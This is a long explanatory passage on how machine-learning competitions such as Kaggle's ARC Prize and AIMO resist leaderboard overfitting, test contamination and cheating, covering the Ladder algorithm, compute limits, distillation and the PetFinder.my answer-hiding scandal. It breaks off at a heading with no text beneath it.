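Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, which they call the Ladder, that shows a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a margin the organiser chooses. Suppose the margin is 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100, and the leaderboard shows 40 for a team. If the team's next version scores 43, the leaderboard still shows 40. If the version after that scores 47, the leaderboard shows 45, because the system rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of 5.

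Most submissions therefore produce the same uninformative result, "no clear improvement". With a margin of 5 points, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times before it reaches 100, however many programs the team submits. Blum and Hardt's proof relies on this limit. An entrant's next submission can depend on everything the leaderboard has shown so far, but the Ladder allows comparatively few different histories of displayed scores. Blum and Hardt count the programs that could arise from all these histories, then bound the chance that any of them has a score far from its true level.

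With a suitable margin, the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so an entrant gains little from making thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). They left the gap between these two bounds as an open problem.

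To test the Ladder, they simulated a contest with 12,000 yes-or-no answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The simulated entrant had no knowledge of the subject and used only the feedback from random guesses. On a leaderboard like Kaggle's, its public score rose well above chance, even though its answers to the other 8,000 questions were no better than coin flips. Under the Ladder, its public score stayed close to chance. They used a version of the Ladder that sets the margin through a statistical test, so the organiser does not have to choose one.

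"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also recalculates the leaderboards of a real Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, using 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder algorithm gave almost the same rankings as Kaggle had, so it would have done little harm to honest entrants. The contest had too little overfitting to show whether the algorithm would have helped them.

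The Ladder suits large tests better than small ones. With 100 questions and 100 submissions, its error bound of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), ignoring the constant multiplier, is about 0.45, or 45 percentage points, which is too large to be of much use. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. Entrants with several accounts also cause difficulty. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

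### Overfitting in past Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how much entrants had overfitted to public leaderboards. It covered 120 Kaggle contests that had at least 1,000 submissions each and required programs to sort items into categories. Kaggle had recorded a public and a private score for every submission. If entrants had tuned their programs to the public questions, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

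The researchers compared the two scores for all submissions and then for the top 10% by public score, where they expected any tuning to be most visible. For the contests scored by the percentage of correct answers, they also calculated how large a gap a random split of the same questions would produce.

They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by percentage correct, the average gap was within 2 percentage points and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. The contest on predicting insurance purchases received 24,532 submissions, but the public scores of its best entries were only about one point too high. Many gaps were larger than a random division of the test set would produce, especially among top submissions, but with hundreds of thousands of test items even a trivial gap is statistically detectable. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of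 the site's first 15 years, likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

Blum and Hardt had suggested that one reason for such results is that many entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version scores well above their previous best, and ignore small differences. In effect, these entrants follow the Ladder's rule on their own.

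The study is less reassuring about ARC and AIMO, whose tests are much smaller. Five of the 34 contests had unusually large gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the questions into two comparable parts. The other four had small or effectively small test sets. One had a public set of 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not treat these cases as examples of overfitting, because small tests give noisy scores anyway. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. AIMO uses 50 problems for each leaderboard and ARC uses 120 puzzles, and organisers are unlikely to be able to get 10,000 olympiad problems written for a contest.

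Their results also led them to question whether limits on reusing a test set make scores more reliable. The study can't settle this because Kaggle already restricted how often entrants could submit, and some might have behaved differently without those restrictions.

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately compared scores rather than rankings. When many teams have nearly equal scores, one or two questions can move a team many places, even if nobody has overfitted. The reshuffle that Nakago saw in the third AIMO prize is therefore not by itself evidence of tuning.

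### New questions

If organisers write new questions for each contest, competitors cannot learn anything specific about them from the scores of earlier contests. Questions that are really new also cannot have appeared in an older model's training data. The second AIMO prize used newly written problems, so it had both advantages.

Writing new questions is expensive, which is one reason to get more information from each one. Nakago suggests that future AIMO contests could let a program submit several answers to a problem, with its confidence in each. Scores would then depend less on luck, because a program that split its confidence between two answers could get some credit if one was right. But he notes that this would also make it easier to probe the leaderboard. More precise scores give more information to anyone trying to extract the answers.

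Hidden questions can also lose their value without leaking. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. The organisers take this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC material. They argue that a model can overfit to a hidden set if the public puzzles resemble it closely enough, and say that this is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell how much it helps.

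The Konwinski Prize went further by collecting its test questions after the deadline, so entrants could not have stored the answers or tuned their programs to the questions. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, set up this programming contest on Kaggle and promised $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90%. When submissions for the first round closed in March 2025, with 616 teams entered, Konwinski (2025) wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers would now begin collecting the test set.

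The entrants got the result in July. Brandom (2025), in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, named the winner as Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a prompt engineer from Brazil. He received $50,000 for solving 7.5% of the problems, according to Latif (2025), in *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%*. Latif contrasts the contest with SWE-bench, a coding test whose problems are public and may have been in a model's training data. The low score is consistent with such exposure inflating results elsewhere, but the contest's problems may simply have been harder. The entries also date from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

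## Limits on hardware and running time

Cutting the network connection stops entrants from calling commercial models during the scoring run, but it doesn't limit how much computation they use, so organisers also fix the machine and the running time. If the machine were big enough, an entrant could attach the weights of a very large open-weight model and have it answer the questions. Another entrant could skip language models and write a program that tries millions of combinations of simple operations on each puzzle until one fits the examples.

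Competitions limit the memory, running time and money a program can use, and a program can be well within one limit and far exceed another. Memory determines how large a model the machine can hold. Running time determines how much output the model can generate, or how many candidates a search can test. Money is measured as the cost of the machine for the hours it runs, which allows comparison between contests that use different hardware.

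### The machines

ARC Prize has published the most about cost. Chollet and colleagues estimated that computing for one entry cost about $10 in 2024, and the *ARC Prize 2025* competition page put it at about $50 a year later. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* refers only to "the Kaggle efficiency limits". Nguyen and Trinh (2026), who entered that track, describe a machine with four 24 GB L4 graphics processors (GPUs) running for 12 hours in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. ARC Prize lets entrants on the ARC-AGI-3 track choose among several machines, and reserves the most powerful, which has an RTX Pro 6000, for them.

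The figures for the AIMO prizes come from entrants. *Data Understanding*, a set of notes on the first prize, gives the number of problems. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes a five-hour wait for each score in the second prize, and *Model Capability Dominates* gives the machine and time limit for the third.

| Contest | GPU | Total GPU memory | Hours | Questions | Approximate value of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
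| ARC Prize 2024 | one P100 | 16 GB | 12 | 100 | $10 |
| ARC Prize 2025 | four L4s | 96 GB | 12 | 240 | $50 |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | four L4s | 96 GB | 12 | 240 | $50, at the 2025 value |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | none, two T4s, one P100 or one RTX Pro 6000 | up to 96 GB | — | — | — |
| AIMO 1 | — | — | — | 50 public, 50 private | — |
| AIMO 2 | — | — | about 5 | 50 per score | — |
| AIMO 3 | one H100 | 80 GB | 5 | 50 per score | — |

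Dashes mark figures that these sources do not give.

In 2025, the 12-hour limit allowed an average of 180 seconds of wall-clock time (ordinary elapsed time) for each of the 240 puzzles. With four GPUs, that came to 12 GPU-minutes per puzzle. Dividing $50 by 240 gives about $0.21 per puzzle, close to the $0.20 in the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*.

In 2024, each puzzle was allowed 432 seconds on a single P100, which was worth about $0.10. The value of the compute for a whole run rose fivefold in a year, but the value per puzzle only doubled because the number of puzzles also more than doubled. The third AIMO prize allows five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes each, on a much faster GPU.

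### Memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in GPU memory. Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, and a byte has eight bits, so:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for language models, or three times the memory of an H100. At 4 bits it needs 60 GB and fits on one H100. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, more than five times the combined memory of the four L4s.

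The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, and *Model Capability Dominates* reports that its weights took up about 75 GB of the H100's 80 GB, or about 5.1 bits per parameter. The paper labels the weights as FP8, an 8-bit format, but at 8 bits they would need about 117 GB, more than the GPU holds. Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, described the limit in that contest as roughly gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. This is only a forum post, but a 4-bit format fits the reported 75 GB much better than FP8 does. Such formats usually take slightly more than 4 bits per weight. In the one that Nguyen and Trinh use, every 16 values share an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

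Besides the weights, memory has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. With gpt-oss-120b on the H100, about 5 GB remained for this cache, and eight attempts at a problem had to share it. A slightly larger model might still have loaded, but it would have left room for fewer attempts.

The time limit makes it impractical to get around the memory limit by leaving the weights on disk and reading them in pieces. Suppose a model has 500 GB of weights, uses all of them for every token, and reads them from disk at 5 GB a second. Each pass through the weights takes 100 seconds, so a 12-hour run has time for 432 passes. Even if the program worked on every puzzle at once, each answer could be only 432 tokens long. At one token per cell, that would cover less than half of the largest ARC grid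 and leave no tokens for reasoning.

### Running time

A time limit effectively caps how many tokens a language model can generate. Nguyen and Trinh measured about 490 tokens a second from Qwen3.8-27B on the four L4s, or about 21 million tokens in 12 hours. They estimate that the hidden puzzles have about 340 test inputs in total, because some puzzles ask for more than one output grid. This leaves about 62,000 tokens for each input, which is enough for one long attempt but not two, although the rules allow two answers.

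An attempt that is cut short usually fails. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's tests on public puzzles, the model had to answer once it had written 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Only 14 of the 168 attempts that reached this cap were correct, compared with 109 of the 176 that finished on their own. The unfinished attempts were probably on harder puzzles, which would explain some of the gap. But when the cap was raised to 88,000 tokens for every attempt, the program left some inputs unanswered and its score on the semi-private set fell from 26.81% to 18.89%.

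Even a tiny model can take too long to run. CompressARC, which won a paper award in 2025, has only 76,000 parameters, which would fit in less than a megabyte. It starts from random weights on each puzzle. According to the organisers' 2025 technical report, it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours on one card or 20 hours on four, unless the program ran several puzzles on each card at once.

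A program that overruns may lose its whole score. In its *GPT OSS on Kaggle* template for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize advises entrants to set a low time limit for each game, because a run that takes too long fails with the error "scorecard not produced in time". The AIMO program in *Model Capability Dominates* answers 0 to every remaining problem if less than 30 seconds are left, so that it gets through all 50 before Kaggle stops it.

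### Money

Entrants don't pay for the scoring run and can't pay for a larger one. In 2025, ARC Prize's grand prize also required a score of 85% at a cost of about $2.50 per puzzle. At that rate, a run of 240 puzzles would cost $600, twelve times the value ARC Prize gave to the Kaggle machine, so the machine was a much tighter limit than the cost requirement.

The cap also limits the expense for whoever provides the machines. If each of the 15,154 entries to ARC Prize 2025 had used its full $50 of computing, the total would have been worth about $758,000, more than that year's $700,000 grand prize. The actual total was probably much lower, since programs crash or finish early.

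### Fitting a program into the limits

The most direct way to save memory is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The loss of accuracy can be very small. Nguyen and Trinh compared two versions of a model they had trained, and the 16-bit version solved 50 of 172 public test inputs while the mostly 4-bit version solved 51. They capped attempts at 32,000 tokens and did not establish that the result holds for longer ones.

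They also removed parts of a model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. It runs quickly because it uses only about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time, but the machine still has to hold them all. Nguyen and Trinh cut the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 384 and then to 296, choosing which to keep largely by how much the model relied on each. Together with some other savings, this increased the room for work in progress from 0.55 million tokens to 1.96 million. The resulting program scored 56.67% on the semi-private set, their best result.

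Other entrants choose a small model and use the time to adapt it. In test-time training, the program adjusts the model's weights during the scored run, using the examples given with each test puzzle. NVARC, the winning team of ARC Prize 2025, released a program that does this with a 4-billion-parameter model. For each puzzle, the program makes 128 altered copies of the examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. It trains a small set of extra weights on these copies, predicts the answer, and resets the extra weights before the next puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh found that one puzzle took between 517 and 1,371 seconds on one L4, compared with an average allowance of 720 GPU-seconds.

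Test-time training seems to be worth the time it takes. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% over four runs. It scored 10.42% in a single run without test-time training or NVARC's method of searching for answers, even though a larger model helped choose among its answers. Chollet and colleagues reported in 2024 that, without test-time training, no model that predicted grids directly had scored above 11% on the original puzzles.

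Generating many candidate programs with a language model is harder to fit into 12 hours. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis compared writing new programs with improving earlier ones. Improving earlier programs looked worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands had been written for each puzzle, and even a quantised model with 4 billion parameters could not write that many on the four L4 GPUs.

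The AIMO program in *Model Capability Dominates* has no advance access to later problems. It reserves 15 minutes for startup and delays, then divides the remaining time equally among the remaining problems, which gives the first problem 342 seconds. It makes eight attempts at a problem at once and stops when four agree on an answer greater than 1. Stopping early on an easy problem leaves more time for later ones.

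Making more attempts per problem in the same time can lower the score. With the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts per problem averaged 31 out of 50 over three runs, while 32 attempts scored 26. With 32 attempts, each had less time, and the share that were correct fell from 61% to 52%. However, the result for 32 attempts comes from a single run, and the three runs with eight attempts ranged from 28 to 35.

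In the ARC-AGI-2 track, where the program has access to all the puzzles, Nguyen and Trinh's version of NVARC's program starts with the ones that need the least computation. It gives each puzzle between 20 and 50 minutes, depending on how much time and how many puzzles remain. Nguyen and Trinh also moved the program's own deadline from ten minutes before the 12-hour limit to ten minutes after it, and Kaggle still scored the runs. With these and a few other changes, the average score rose from 31.72% to 33.06%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

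### AlexNot

AlexNot, Case and Danger's program for ARC-AGI-2, uses very little of the available hardware. It has no neural network. Instead, it repeatedly varies the more promising candidate programs to find a short one that turns each example input into the right output. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report an average of 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035, so all 240 puzzles would cost less than one cent.

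Case and Danger report that AlexNot finished all 240 puzzles in under five minutes on the contest machine. At 30 seconds each, the puzzles would take a single processor core two hours, so at least 24 cores must have shared the work. The GPUs were idle. The run took less than 1% of the time allowed, and Case and Danger used the rest to run NVARC's 2025 program too. The combined entry scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

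It is hard to tell from one score how much AlexNot added. The combined entry scored about 2.6 points above NVARC's average in Nguyen and Trinh's four runs, or roughly three more puzzles out of 120. When they repeated identical configurations of NVARC's program, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so luck could account for much of the difference. A real gain is still plausible because Chollet and colleagues report that program search and direct prediction of grids tend to solve different puzzles.

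On its own, AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. The top three private scores of 2025 were 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, so AlexNot's score is close only to third place, although Case and Danger call it on par with all three. AlexNot's score also comes from puzzles that anyone can study in advance, unlike the private ones.

### Whether caps favour ideas over spending

AlexNot suggests that a cap on computing power need not exclude an unusual idea, because a program that needs little computation can run within the cap. Results from the 2024 contest support this. The best online entry, ranked on a separate leaderboard, scored about the same as the best offline entry despite having about 1,000 times the computing allowance. Chollet and colleagues inferred that better algorithms matter a great deal and that massive computing power may not be necessary.

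The caps apply only to the scoring run, so a richer entrant can spend more on computing beforehand. According to NVIDIA, heavy reasoning methods did not fit within the 12 hours Kaggle allowed every entrant, and NVARC moved that reasoning to before the run, where it helped produce training data.

A capped contest can also reward a method that its organisers consider uninteresting. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles. A later analysis found that all the entries together had solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search, which tries many combinations of basic operations. In their paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the private puzzles might be vulnerable to this method, and that the benchmark "may reward computational power".

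No single entry solved 49% within the limits. The figure counts a puzzle as solved if any team solved it. To match it, a single entry would have to run all those searches within its own time limit and then pick from the answers they proposed. The organisers called the combined strategy "relatively low-compute" in their report on the 2024 contest, but described the methods as "computationally intensive" in the later paper. The best single entry to use brute-force search reached 40%, according to Chollet and colleagues. This tied for the second-highest score among the 2024 prizewinners, behind the winner's 53.5%.

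The organisers designed a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, to be less open to brute force, and the winning program from 2020 scored only 1.6% on it. Tighter limits on hardware and running time would have been a poor substitute, because they would also have hurt slower, more interesting methods.

Better use of the same hardware and time can raise scores a lot. Nguyen and Trinh raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03% on the semi-private set without extra hardware for the run. Some of the gain came from further training, but most came from how they ran the model. For example, they made sure every input got a long first attempt, and they had the model write programs that they could check against the examples. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.36% with no time limit, so careful scheduling and checking made up for the limit in this case. Switching to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then added more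 than 12 points.

In the third AIMO prize, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than anything entrants did with it. *Model Capability Dominates* reports a gap of about 8 points out of 50 between gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. None of the alternative prompts reliably improved on the original. The paper advises entrants to use the largest model that fits. OpenAI had already paid to train both models, and every entrant could download them for free.

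## What entrants can prepare before the run

A scoring run lasts a few hours, but ARC Prize 2025 was open for more than seven months. During that time entrants could search the web, rent as many processors as they could afford and consult any commercial model. They could include whatever they made or found in their entries as code, data or weights. The main limit of offline evaluation is that Kaggle controls what a program does during the run but has little control over how the entrant made it.

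Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that a platform which runs every entry offline "can guarantee no hidden test data is leaked". This is reasonable if it means that an entrant's program cannot send the test questions out, but the guarantee does not cover test answers that entrants found elsewhere and included in their entry.

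### What can go into an entry

Organisers allow open-weight models. ARC Prize gives entrants a template for running one and reports that one of the three winners of its mid-2026 prize started from that template.

Using public data is nearly as uncontroversial. An entrant in the first AIMO prize wrote in *Data Understanding* that external data would be crucial because the contest's own training data was tiny. The entrant's notes link to collections of problems and solutions from two American school competitions, the AMC 12 and the AIME.

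Entrants can also create their own training data, called synthetic data. For example, they can write a short script that rotates the public ARC puzzles, or use a language model to generate new ones. Training a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger model is called distillation. The winners of the second AIMO prize and ARC Prize 2025 both relied on large amounts of machine-written data, and both published it.

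Hand-written solvers, such as Case and Danger's AlexNot with its pattern-matchers for basic concepts, bring in the entrant's own understanding of the problem. They become more doubtful as they narrow from methods, such as a routine that completes mirror images, to stored answers written as code, such as a routine that checks for a seven-by-seven grid with two red cells in the top row and then prints one particular grid.

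Storing answers is plainly cheating, and it is easy to hide. Fifty answers between 0 and 99,999 fit into a little over 100 bytes, while the weights of gpt-oss-120b take up tens of gigabytes. An entrant who had the questions could also train a model on them until it reproduced the answers, leaving no list in the files to find.

All of this material is on the machine when the program starts, and the scoring run does nothing to tell one kind from another.

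### How NemoSkills trained its model

NVIDIA's team, NemoSkills, won the second AIMO prize with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by a much larger model. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* describes the process.

The problem set began with 620,000 discussions from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post and solve competition problems. The team used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for most of the sorting. The model extracted the problem from each discussion, along with the answer if someone had posted one. The team discarded multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems with missing context. They had the model rewrite proof problems as questions with a definite answer, and removed problems that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks. About 540,000 problems remained.

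Two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, then wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, with more attempts at the harder ones. R1 produced 4.2 million solutions and QwQ-32B produced 1 million. Of these 5.2 million, the team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer, 2.7 million from R1 and 0.5 million from QwQ-32B.

This filter tests only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning could pass. Where the team had no answer from the forum, the team treated the most common answer among the attempts as correct, so an error that most attempts shared would also have passed.

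These totals describe the dataset that NVIDIA published after the contest, but the winning team used only part of it. The team started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a model that had learned to continue text but not yet to solve problems at length, and trained it eight times over on 2.2 million solutions. All the solutions came from R1, and none answered a rewritten proof problem.

The model also had to learn to write and run Python code while solving a problem. The team could not get R1 to produce example solutions that did this, however they phrased the request. They turned to LIMO-Qwen-32B, which had been trained on only a small amount of reasoning material and still followed instructions well. It generated 1.2 million solutions, but much of the code in them only rechecked arithmetic the model had already done. The team therefore used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to grade each piece of code on whether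 it found something new and how much it contributed. After this and some simpler filters, they kept 15,000 solutions.

The team briefly trained its model on those 15,000, then averaged the model's weights from before and after this training, counting the earlier weights for 30% and the later ones for 70%. On 256 recent competition problems, with each answer chosen by a vote among 16 attempts, the averaged model got 69.1% right, compared with 62.9% for the earlier version and 66.8% for the later one.

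The team's benchmark results give some idea of how much of R1's ability carried over to the entry. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved per attempt, averaged over 64 attempts. HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoSkills' contest model, 14 billion parameters | 73.7 | 57.9 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model, 14 billion parameters | 65.8 | 48.4 | 40.1 |
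| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 53.0 |

The contest model reached between 90% and 95% of R1's score on each test. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights would need about 336 GB even at 4 bits each, while the contest machine's four L4 graphics processors have 96 GB in total. The hardware limit therefore excluded R1 but allowed a model that performed nearly as well on problems of this kind. The comparison may slightly favor the smaller model, because it had learned to use Python and R1 had not.

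### How NVARC made its puzzles

Teams can download hundreds of thousands of olympiad problems to train on. ARC puzzles are much scarcer, so NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won ARC Prize 2025, had to make its own.

NVIDIA describes a pipeline that broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new puzzles in stages, using "progressively stronger open-weight models". In its announcement, the company does not name the models or the tests that a new puzzle had to pass. The NVARC team has published its prompts and scripts, though, and its code repository links to 103,000 synthetic puzzles and another 3.2 million augmented ones, which are altered copies.

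Checking an invented puzzle is harder than checking a solution to a forum problem, because nobody has posted the right answer. Entrants can instead have a language model write a program that draws both the input and output grids. This guarantees that the two grids follow the same rule, although the rule may still be too obscure or dull to be worth training on.

NVARC trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on puzzles it had produced with larger models, and based the rest of its main program on the ARChitects' winning program from 2024. It also added an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a network designed by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. The original has only 7 million parameters, and *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it won first prize for papers in the same contest.

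### Is a distilled entry self-contained?

NemoSkills' entry worked out its answers during the run from its own files. R1 never received the hidden problems, and the entry's smaller model could not query R1 for help. The smaller model failed on 16 of the 50 problems. Such an entry is a good result for a sponsor who wants a public model that can reason about mathematics.

If the contest is meant to show what entrants can achieve with modest resources, NemoSkills' score is misleading, because much of the ability came from R1 and the contest's hardware cap doesn't cover the resources used to train R1.

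This objection is a bigger problem for ARC than for AIMO. The ARC organisers write that it should not be possible to prepare for any of their tasks in advance, but NVARC prepared with a hundred thousand synthetic puzzles. NVIDIA says that after this preparation the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". If one of the synthetic puzzles used the same idea as a hidden one, the model would have encountered that idea before the run, which the organisers hoped to avoid.

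However, in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, most of NVARC's score depended on work the program did during the run, using the examples that came with each hidden puzzle.

On balance, it still makes sense to call these entries self-contained, but the objection is a good reason to read the scores carefully. A high score for a 4-billion-parameter model shows what such a model can do after larger models have prepared its training data, and a team without similarly prepared data should not expect to match it.

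### Stored answers in the PetFinder.my contest

In a 2019 Kaggle code competition, the winning team included some of the answers in its entry, and nobody noticed for nine months. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, wanted programs that could predict from an animal's online profile how quickly someone would adopt it, and hoped to use them to help shelters write better profiles. About 2,000 teams took part, according to PetFinder.my (2019), which congratulated the winners on 10 April and said it would work with them to put their programs into use. A team of three called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000.

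The hidden test set contained real animals that PetFinder.my had listed on its public website. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team probably collected the answers automatically from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software, says the answers came from PetFinder.my's website.

The team then disguised the data it had collected. Each row had an identifier that looked random but encoded the answer. The program decoded it through many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It used a stored answer for only one pet in ten, so that its results would not look too good.

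Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth in the contest while still at school in Austria, found the hidden answers after he volunteered to help PetFinder.my build the winning entries into its website. He calculated that without them the program would have scored 0.427526 and placed about 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team in early 2020 and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible, who apologised and said he would return the prize money.

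Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account. Correcting one prediction in ten would remove about a tenth of the program's error, raising a score of 0.43 to just under 0.5. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, also wrote that the team had used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic", and 0.912 would not have been realistic. It may be the score the program could have reached by using every answer it had stored.

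Running the program offline could not have exposed the cheating, because the answers were already in its files. It would have finished normally and returned plausible predictions. Keeping the test file secret did not help either, because the same information was on a public website. BestPetting might still be listed as the winner if PetFinder.my had never tried to use the code.

Public sources have also helped entrants in simpler ways. Sculley and colleagues describe an earthquake prediction contest whose test data had appeared in a research paper, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage. Sculley and colleagues also mention contests in which someone had failed to keep old versions of the test set private.

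ARC and AIMO are less exposed to stored answers than PetFinder.my was. People write their puzzles and problems specifically for the competitions, so an entrant cannot look up the answers on a website. To store them, an entrant would need a leak from someone who had handled the test files.

### Weights that already contain test material

An entrant can also bring in test material without knowing it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and if a test has appeared online, the finished weights may contain parts of it, which researchers call contamination. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested, open or proprietary, had detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets. They give no figures, but as Kaggle staff they are well placed to recognise its data.

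An entrant who downloads such a model usually cannot find out what data it was trained on. Even a public dataset can be hard to trace. Sculley and colleagues quote the description of Nectar, a widely used collection of prompts and chatbot replies. The description lists six other collections as sources of the prompts and credits the replies to several named models, "alongside other existing datasets and models". A test question could have entered Nectar through any of these sources, and a person training on Nectar would have no reason to suspect that it had.

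Distillation can pass contamination from one model to another. If R1 had memorised a published olympiad problem, it could write out the solution, and a smaller model trained on its output would learn that solution. NemoSkills guarded against this by removing problems that closely matched those in popular benchmarks. It could not do the same for the AIMO test because it had not seen the questions.

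Model weights can also encode a test's format without containing any of its hidden questions. ARC Prize's organisers inferred this after Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to ARC's colours unprompted, and they say they cannot tell whether such overfitting is accidental or intentional. Gemini is a commercial model that they tested outside the Kaggle contest, and no entrant could have submitted it. But developers of open-weight models have access to the same public puzzles, so many entrants probably start from weights with similar knowledge.

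Knowing the format is allowed in the Kaggle contest itself. The organisers publish puzzles for entrants to train on, and NVARC's model was trained on far more ARC-style grids than most models are ever likely to be. This contamination mainly makes it harder to tell why a model does well. A high score could come from working out an unfamiliar rule or from training on many similar rules.

### Questions and answers that do not exist yet

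New questions protect against both stored answers and contaminated weights. Sculley and colleagues recommend testing models on data created after the models were trained. They also propose a strict rule of thumb: a test has leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that standard, ARC's semi-private puzzles have already leaked, even if the companies that received them kept no copy.

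The AIMO organisers had an international team of mathematicians write new problems. Sculley and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that these problems had leaked, but a mathematician may unknowingly write a problem that closely resembles one posted on a forum years earlier. If a model's training data include 540,000 forum problems, the earlier problem may well be among them. Sculley and colleagues want test questions that are not too similar to anything in a model's training data, but they do not specify how similar is too similar, and nobody can make the comparison when the training data are secret.

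Some contests can use questions that nobody can answer yet. CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest with 1,625 teams, gave entrants protein sequences and asked them to predict functions that biologists had not yet established in the laboratory. The organisers scored the entries months later against newly published findings, so entrants could not have stored the answers in advance and the organisers could not have leaked them.

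The Konwinski Prize achieved something similar by freezing the entries for three months while its organisers gathered new programming problems. PetFinder.my could have done the same by scoring the programs on animals it listed after the deadline, which would have made BestPetting's collection of answers useless. The contest would have taken some months longer, because PetFinder.my would have had to wait to see how quickly people adopted the animals.

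The ARC and AIMO organizers cannot wait for answers in this way, because whoever writes a puzzle or an olympiad problem has to know its solution. They could write the questions after the deadline, but they would still need a separate set of hidden questions for the public leaderboard.

### Cut-off dates and fully open models

If the questions already exist, an organiser can restrict entrants to models released before a certain date. For example, a model released in March cannot have learned problems written in April. Release dates are easy to check, so this rule is much more practical than one about training data. However, entrants cannot use better models that appear later, which can be a serious loss in a contest that lasts for months.

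A cut-off date for models does not stop entrants from training a permitted model further after that date. An entrant could take a model from March and train it on solutions that a much newer model wrote in August. To prevent this, the organiser would have to apply the date to the training data as well, and rely on entrants to report honestly where the data came from.

In September 2024, AIMO Prize (2024) announced that the second progress prize would have "updated ways open-source AI models can be used", with the full rules to follow at launch. Those rules allowed entrants to distill a recent model. NemoSkills won with a model trained on solutions from R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

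The AIMO contest of June 2026 restricts models differently, by requiring base models from three families whose developers publish their training data. This makes it possible to search the data for a test problem, or something close to it, instead of guessing from a release date whether a model has seen it. AIMO Prize also has experts grade full proofs of six problems in that contest, so a memorized numerical answer would help an entrant very little. But the restriction as announced applies to base models, and by itself does not prevent an entrant from training one of them further on solutions by a closed commercial model, which could introduce contamination that nobody can trace.

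### Rules about outside data

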